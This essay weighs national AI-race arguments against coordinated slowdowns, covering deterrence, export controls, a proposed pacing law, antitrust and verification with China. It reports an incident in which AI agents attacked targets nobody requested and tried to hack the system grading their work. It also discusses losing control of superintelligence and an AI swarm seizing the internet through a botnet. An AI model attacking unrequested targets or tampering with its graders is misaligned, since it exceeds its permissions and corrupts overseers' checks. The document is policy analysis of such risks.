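When a careful company slows down, the lead usually passes to another company, and one government can often regulate both. But a country that slows down may lose the lead to a foreign government that nobody can regulate, so many people who would accept limits on AI companies still want their own country to race.

The national version of the asymmetry argument has four premises and a conclusion:

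1. Superintelligence will give the first country that has it decisive power over the others.
2. A rival, usually China, is racing to build it.
3. A rival's victory would be far worse than the dangers of a race.
4. Racing makes the rival's victory less likely.
5. So the country should race.

If the premises are true, the cost of overbuilding hardly matters, because a country's independence is worth far more than even a wasted trillion dollars.

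### Who makes the national argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought the survival of the free world would depend on who built it first.

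The Trump administration took up the language of a race a year later. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement in which Donald Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, quoted in Asia Times, compares the contest to the space race and says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will gain economic and military benefits. This goal differs from Aschenbrenner's, because a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

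In a January 2026 essay, Amodei imagined one government controlling the only "country of geniuses" and compared fighting it to a war between mice and humans. He argued that such a government could command swarms of armed drones, read all electronic communications and tailor propaganda to each citizen. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but he argued that AI would remove that limit. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. He added that the Chinese people were the most likely victims.

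Zuckerberg applied the asymmetry to national security in the August 2026 essay that Meta published, writing that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any specific issue in developing it. He considered even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", so he objected to any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month".

Meta's own plans fit poorly with that warning. On the day the essay came out, Axios reported that Meta would soon release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a model then close behind the leaders. Chinese laboratories could download those weights as easily as anyone else. Zuckerberg's goal of having people around the world build on American open models is reasonable, but a company that feared losing a month's lead would be reluctant to give its models away.

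### From a better model to military dominance

A country with the best AI model doesn't automatically have the best army. In *The Race to What*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another has more robots in its factories. Bauschard points out that to turn a good model into a fleet of drones, a country also needs minerals, components, energy, factories and military units trained to use the drones.

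Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for decisive power. AI has to improve in a very rapid leap, or other countries will have time to catch up or interfere. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no country has decisive power over one that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A small lead could meet the first condition if AI greatly speeds up research. If military research went ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed. That might be decisive in cyberattacks, which don't need factories. It would matter less for weapons that people have to test and manufacture, and a rival's five-year-old nuclear missiles would still work.

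It is much harder to judge whether superintelligence could meet the second condition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A country with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberattack, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize the rival's nuclear weapons, perhaps by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or by building a working missile defense.

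*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle in advance whether they would, and compare people trying to do so with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

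Amodei replies to the skeptics that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear weapons. He also thinks a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. His argument is a good reason to take the possibility of decisive power seriously. It gives much less support to Zuckerberg's claim about a single month, because a month's lead would bring decisive power only if AI were improving extraordinarily fast.

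### What China is trying to do

In public, China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Rendall and colleagues also suspect technology companies of exaggerating the threat, since fear of China helps them argue against regulation.

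This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government with a secret program wouldn't announce it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. However, Chinese companies have publicly released the weights of many of their best models. That would make little sense if they were building a secret weapon, although they could be keeping stronger models to themselves.

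China's supply of compute is better evidence of whether it can win the race than of whether it is trying to. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind the United States in its ability to make advanced chips in large numbers. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers, though the sources define a data center differently and a simple count ignores their size. China might want to win but lack the compute to do it, in which case the United States has less reason to hurry.

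The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, lists looser export controls among the ways the security response has differed from what he expected.

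But China could reach superintelligence without racing for it. Its companies are only months behind and have ordinary commercial reasons to keep going. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. That is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but it gives little reason to go faster, because a country can stay ahead without racing if its rival isn't racing either. Americans who act on the second premise could also make it true, since Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

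### How bad a rival's victory would be

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might take an enormous risk to avoid losing. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

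Most people would probably say that extinction is worse. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that domination is a fraction b as bad as extinction. Measured in extinctions, building costs 0.1, and holding back costs

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × b).

The two are equal when b is about 44%, so building makes sense only to someone who thinks Chinese domination would be at least 44% as bad as the end of humanity. If the chance that China builds superintelligence is 12% instead of 20%, that threshold rises to 81%. If the chance is below 10%, building makes no sense even to someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. This is why Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

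People have disagreed about this kind of choice since the first nuclear weapons. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than extinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials who think this way could accept an extinction risk of 10% or more. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view. When scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, which is about 33,000 times lower than 10%.

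A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would come much closer to being as bad as extinction than earlier tyrannies did, because people could never undo it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear this possibility, which is the best reason for choosing a high value of b.

An American victory could end in dictatorship too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, and that a race would lead them to develop it quickly and secretly, without public input. Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, which also includes AI companies like his own. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI but never to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

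The United States has courts and elections that could stop a would-be dictator, so the danger is presumably smaller there than in China. But even a small danger matters in the example, because the United States would certainly have superintelligence if it built it, while China might never build it. Someone who thinks dictatorship is as bad as extinction has the strongest reason to build, but an 11% chance that an American victory would lead to a similar dictatorship is enough to cancel that reason.

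### Whether a rival would wait to lose

A government that believed superintelligence would bring decisive power would have good reason to stop a rival from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt its rival's training runs, then openly attack the cooling systems or power plants of its data centers. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centers. Building a data center underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but spies and hackers could still get in.

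For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024. They think China "would not sit idle" while the United States built it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma. If spying works, China can copy the American project and keep up. If spying fails, China may attack before the project is finished. They see three ways out:

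- China might not realize what is at stake, but then it has no reason to race.
- The United States might hide the project, but large data centers are hard to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety.

An attack is still far from certain. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as computing. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the AI race in which the countries that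 were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could convince China that its chance to act is running out, in which case success in the race would itself raise the risk of war. In the example above, a 10% chance of provoking a war as bad as Chinese domination would cancel the benefit of building, even for someone who thinks domination is as bad as extinction.

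If China could easily sabotage an American project, the United States could probably sabotage a Chinese one, so it wouldn't have to finish first to protect itself. It would instead need good intelligence about Chinese projects and the ability to disrupt them. The case for racing is stronger if sabotage is difficult, but then a country that is falling behind may think it has to use bombs.

### Winning with a system nobody can control

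Winning the race doesn't help a country that loses control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions that would give the winner decisive power, and so make winning matter most, also make losing control more likely. A system that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a very rapid leap in capability would leave researchers little time to check whether their safety methods still worked.

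Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fully automated AI research. They write that if people started it at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

Amodei replies that a Chinese project would be more dangerous than an American one. In a September 2026 essay that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If he is right, an American victory lowers the risk of catastrophe as well as the risk of foreign domination.

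There is little evidence for this difference. OpenAI's hacking incident came to light only two months before Amodei wrote. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Some Chinese developers may be even more careless, but the difference has to be large enough to outweigh the extra danger from racing.

The United States can also make a Chinese project safer without beating it. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

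### Spending a lead on safety

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models is the best guide to the American lead, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Based on 2026 estimates from Epoch AI and a British government institute, the lead is probably about four to seven months. It could be longer, since Chinese models did worse on the harder tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in October. Public models also don't show what companies in either country are keeping back.

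A country with a lead can try to finish as far ahead as possible, or it can spend the extra months on safety and finish just ahead. Aschenbrenner thought the United States should build up a lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for work on alignment. Zuckerberg accepts the principle too. He wrote that if American companies get more than a few months ahead, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". In his September essay, Amodei gives a firmer rule, that the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead.

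At the rate in Gan's central case, six months of safety research would remove about 41% of the danger. But if American companies used their whole six-month lead for that research, they would finish level with their Chinese rivals.

Amodei's limit may be too strict. Chinese companies stay close partly by learning from American methods and models, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too. This suggests that a six-month pause would shrink the American lead by less than six months, though it would be unwise to rely on this effect for a pause of several years.

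Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. The plan assumes that China won't attack while the United States builds its lead, and that the American government will want to use that lead to work on safety.

### Slowing the rival instead

A country can lengthen its lead by building faster or by slowing its rival, and the two approaches affect safety very differently. Suppose American companies could build superintelligence in 24 months and Chinese companies in 30.

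| | US could finish | China could finish | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| US builds six months faster | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
| US builds six months faster and China copies its methods | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| Export controls delay China by a year | month 24 | month 42 | 18 months |

If the United States is determined to finish first, it has until China finishes to build its system and make it safe. Building faster doesn't give the United States more total time, and gives it less if China copies the new methods. But it does leave researchers more time with a finished system, when Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. Delaying China by a year would lengthen a six-month lead to 18 months. At Gan's rate, spending all 18 months on safety would remove about 79% of the danger, compared with 41% for six months.

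Amodei wants the democracies to stop selling China chips, chipmaking machines and data centers. He thinks this would delay China by a few years, and he wants the democracies to use that time to build more carefully. Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips and says they have already slowed foreign laboratories.

Enforcement could be much tighter. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to have a license that names the recipient of each advanced chip, and having inspectors check that the chips are still where they are supposed to be. Chips could also detect which country they are in by measuring signal delays, and shut down if somebody moves them. These proposals are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but they would also make it harder to smuggle chips into China.

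Controls on chips don't stop anyone from stealing a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging app, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Better security would therefore also help protect the American lead, without the US having to build faster.

Some supporters of chip sales reply that the United States gains influence when the rest of the world depends on its technology. Amodei thinks selling chips for influence is a poor trade during the few years that matter most. That follows from his premises, because someone who believes superintelligence will bring decisive power can't consistently care more about market share in chips.

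A better objection to export controls is that they may not delay China for long. The Chinese company Moonshot came close to GPT-5's performance with about an eleventh of the compute, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and China may see them as part of an American attempt to dominate it.

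The extra time also improves safety only if American companies use it. They would still be racing one another, so without an agreement or law covering all of them, they would probably finish in month 24 even if China couldn't finish until month 42.

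## Whether developers can slow down together

The asymmetry argument compares racing with slowing down while competitors keep going. If all the companies hold their models back for the same length of time, none of them falls behind, so a joint slowdown would mostly avoid the loss counted in the argument.

In the earlier example where companies built for year three or year five, each lost $140 billion on average if they all hurried. Suppose that when no rival is ahead, a late company loses only some delayed profit, say $50 billion a year. If all the companies wait, each then loses $15 billion on average. Similarly, in the two-lab game, a lab did far worse by holding back alone than with its rival.

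A joint slowdown still delays the benefits of superintelligence. The delay is worse than if one company slowed down alone, because patients couldn't get a cure sooner from a faster competitor.

Companies that slowed down would still have to pay for the compute they ordered when they expected faster progress. They could keep selling their existing models, but a company with commitments as large as Anthropic's might struggle to afford a long slowdown even if all its rivals joined in.

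### What the companies did in 2026

In research published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that its Claude models already wrote most of the code going into its codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately controlling the pace of this if it kept compounding (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July and eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause", only the option of one.

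John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the petition because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where a company will hold back only if it expects the others to.

On September 12, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's hacking incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

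The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If so, a single accident well short of catastrophe could cost as much as the overspending Zuckerberg was prepared to risk.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes even an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on the same reasoning.

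His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step straight away. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each wrote the same day that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree. The three men gave up nothing by posting this and didn't commit to any particular delay, but their posts are some evidence that the leaders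 of rival companies would rather slow down together than race.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the companies accepted. Each company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the other three layers.

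None of these layers limits how fast a company can improve its models, and the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is therefore better evidence of agreement about auditing than about pace.

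On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. It would let the government block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

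The speed limit would be a waiting period. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic also announced two delays of its own. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

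### How much time these steps gain

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how long each step would delay more advanced AI (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The last column of the table adds a rough calculation of how much danger safety researchers could remove, at the rate in Gan's central case, in the extra time before AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

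| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Danger removed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 8% |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 26% to 35% |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because a company has to wait again for each new model. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumed that the requirement would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A real law would probably exempt small improvements, so a company could make several in a row without waiting.

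By contrast, the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working and most of the progress would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. At Gan's rate, three days of safety research would remove less than 1% of the danger.

That may undervalue the delay. Anthropic said it was mainly for security, and six weeks of security work before a model exists protects that model from its first day, whatever happens to later forecasts. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing the setback to Anthropic, while Lifland was estimating the benefit to the world. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic accepted a substantial setback to gain the world a few days.

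Investors didn't seem to think it was expensive. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). However, they had fallen below their offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

The 60-to-90-day wait easily passes the test for people alive today if the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Delaying superintelligence by 3.5 to 5 months is worthwhile on that test if it lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. At Gan's rate, the delay would lower the risk by five points or more, so the wait would pass even if safety research were only a tenth as productive. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the delay would barely be worthwhile at Gan's full rate.

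### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei wants to slow down but not stop. He thinks a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, because the benefits are so large, and because he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In Lifland's account, the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. They should then go as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China down.

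The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes to do a lot with a year or two. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, and doubts that AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI will shorten that time enough.

Gan's estimates suggest that the time needed depends heavily on the starting risk. At the usual level of safety research, cutting a 5% risk to 1% would take about a year and a half, while cutting a 20% risk to 1% would take almost three years. If a laboratory put all its compute into safety research, the cut from 20% would take about a year. So Amodei's year or two could be enough, but only if companies used the time very differently than they do now. If safety research is much less productive than in Gan's central case, Lifland's estimate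 is closer to right.

They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies can use for AI research, and expects decisions about individual models to involve contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Companies couldn't argue their way around a compute cap, but it would also limit research unrelated to dangerous models unless the rules made exceptions.

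### Those who want to keep going

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown by mid-September. Meta had the clearest objection on record, since Zuckerberg's August essay had argued against delaying American models by even a month. The White House also opposed slowing down. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

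Meta's position isn't entirely consistent. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July petition and wrote in a personal comment that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for". Zuckerberg signed the accord, which didn't require him to slow anything down.

A company that is behind has an extra reason to oppose a joint slowdown, because if everyone stops for the same length of time, it stays behind. But Anthropic's experimental wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law worked the same way, Meta could use a new model right after training it, as long as a rival already had a better one, and it would gain on the leader. Meta might therefore find a waiting period easier to accept than an equal pause for everyone.

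The other companies can't ignore Meta, because its models are only months behind the best ones. If the leaders slowed down by four or five months and Meta didn't, Meta could overtake them, so they would have the same reason to race as before.

### Suspicion of the leader

Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it was about to sell shares to the public. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it would protect Anthropic from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf pointed out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and that Anthropic already did the testing and auditing that Amodei wanted governments to require of everyone.

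This criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. Compulsory audits and evaluators do favor Anthropic, because it has already paid for much of this work and a small competitor would have to start from nothing. But a waiting period that applies only to the leading company would put Anthropic at a disadvantage for as long as it leads, because it would have to wait most often.

Anthropic has a stake in the rules, which is a good reason for someone else to write them, but that stake is not evidence that a slowdown wouldn't make anyone safer.

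Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposed law but objected to the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He accepts that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard he considers "woefully inadequate".

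The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei wants the law to require. A defender can say that Anthropic would be foolish to wait 60 days while its rivals waited none, and that this is why it wants a law. But a defender who says this also concedes that voluntary steps will stay small.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

When Anthropic announced a six-week pause in pretraining, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a cover for racing, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

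In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies may race until disaster simply because each learns too slowly that the other has stopped. Evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten this delay. They could see when a company finished training a model and whether its researchers were already using it to build the next one, which outsiders can't see. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

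He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry paid them well, they would depend on its money. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

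A government could fix both problems fairly simply by charging every frontier company a fee, hiring the evaluators itself, and barring them from working for those companies for some years afterwards. Until it does, evaluators can report only what a company lets them see, which is enough to embarrass a company that cheats but not to stop it.

Developers also need to agree in advance on what would make them slow down. An earlier paper, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. This would keep more options open than a pause of fixed length. However, it would give each developer a reason to avoid tests its model might fail, so outsiders would have to choose and run the tests.

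### Permission to cooperate

American competition law is an immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can look like one. In his September essay, Amodei said that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes what happened next. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They are asking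 for an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and news reports, and have no leaked documents. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A court may well disagree, but any company that talks openly about slowing down with its rivals now has to consider the legal risk.

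Some critics oppose any exemption for the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who may discuss how fast to improve their products could easily move on to prices. Customers would also find it hard to tell whether a delay was for safety or the work of an ordinary cartel.

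A law that set the pace directly would avoid much of this trouble. If Congress required every frontier company to wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree among themselves. The plaintiffs' argument supports this, since they stress that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. An exemption is useful mainly until such a law passes, and a government official could attend the companies' meetings to keep the discussion to safety.

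Such a law may be more likely in 2027. Lotz reported that calls for restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and they want AI companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

### Bringing in China

If China doesn't take part, a slowdown can last only as long as the American lead allows. Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the estimates from open-weight models suggest a lead of four to seven months. Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would use up 3.5 to 5 months of that lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. The United States could probably adopt the waiting period alone, though by the lower estimates it would have little lead left. It could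 not slow down alone for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote more bluntly in a comment on the July petition that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad version could make things worse. Toda's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei that predates his pacing essays, proposes a United Nations process for working out how to verify limits on frontier AI. The process would draw on arms control, where rivals have long had to check on each other without much trust.

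In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident like OpenAI's, but it wouldn't let either country check what the other is building.

Verifying an agreement to slow down is harder than counting missiles. A satellite can find a large data center, but it can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a stronger model, or whether a laboratory waited 60 days before using its latest model for research. Each country would have to let inspectors, or monitoring devices that the other side trusts, into its most valuable laboratories, and both would worry about theft.

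Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips during the talks. This would preserve the American lead and give China something to bargain for, but China may not believe in a joint slowdown that leaves it permanently behind. Lifland's plan of pausing first would be a stronger but riskier signal. The first arms limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, several times as long as the American lead in AI. An early agreement would probably have to be a short freeze that both countries could roughly verify and either could leave. They would negotiate a longer slowdown during the freeze.
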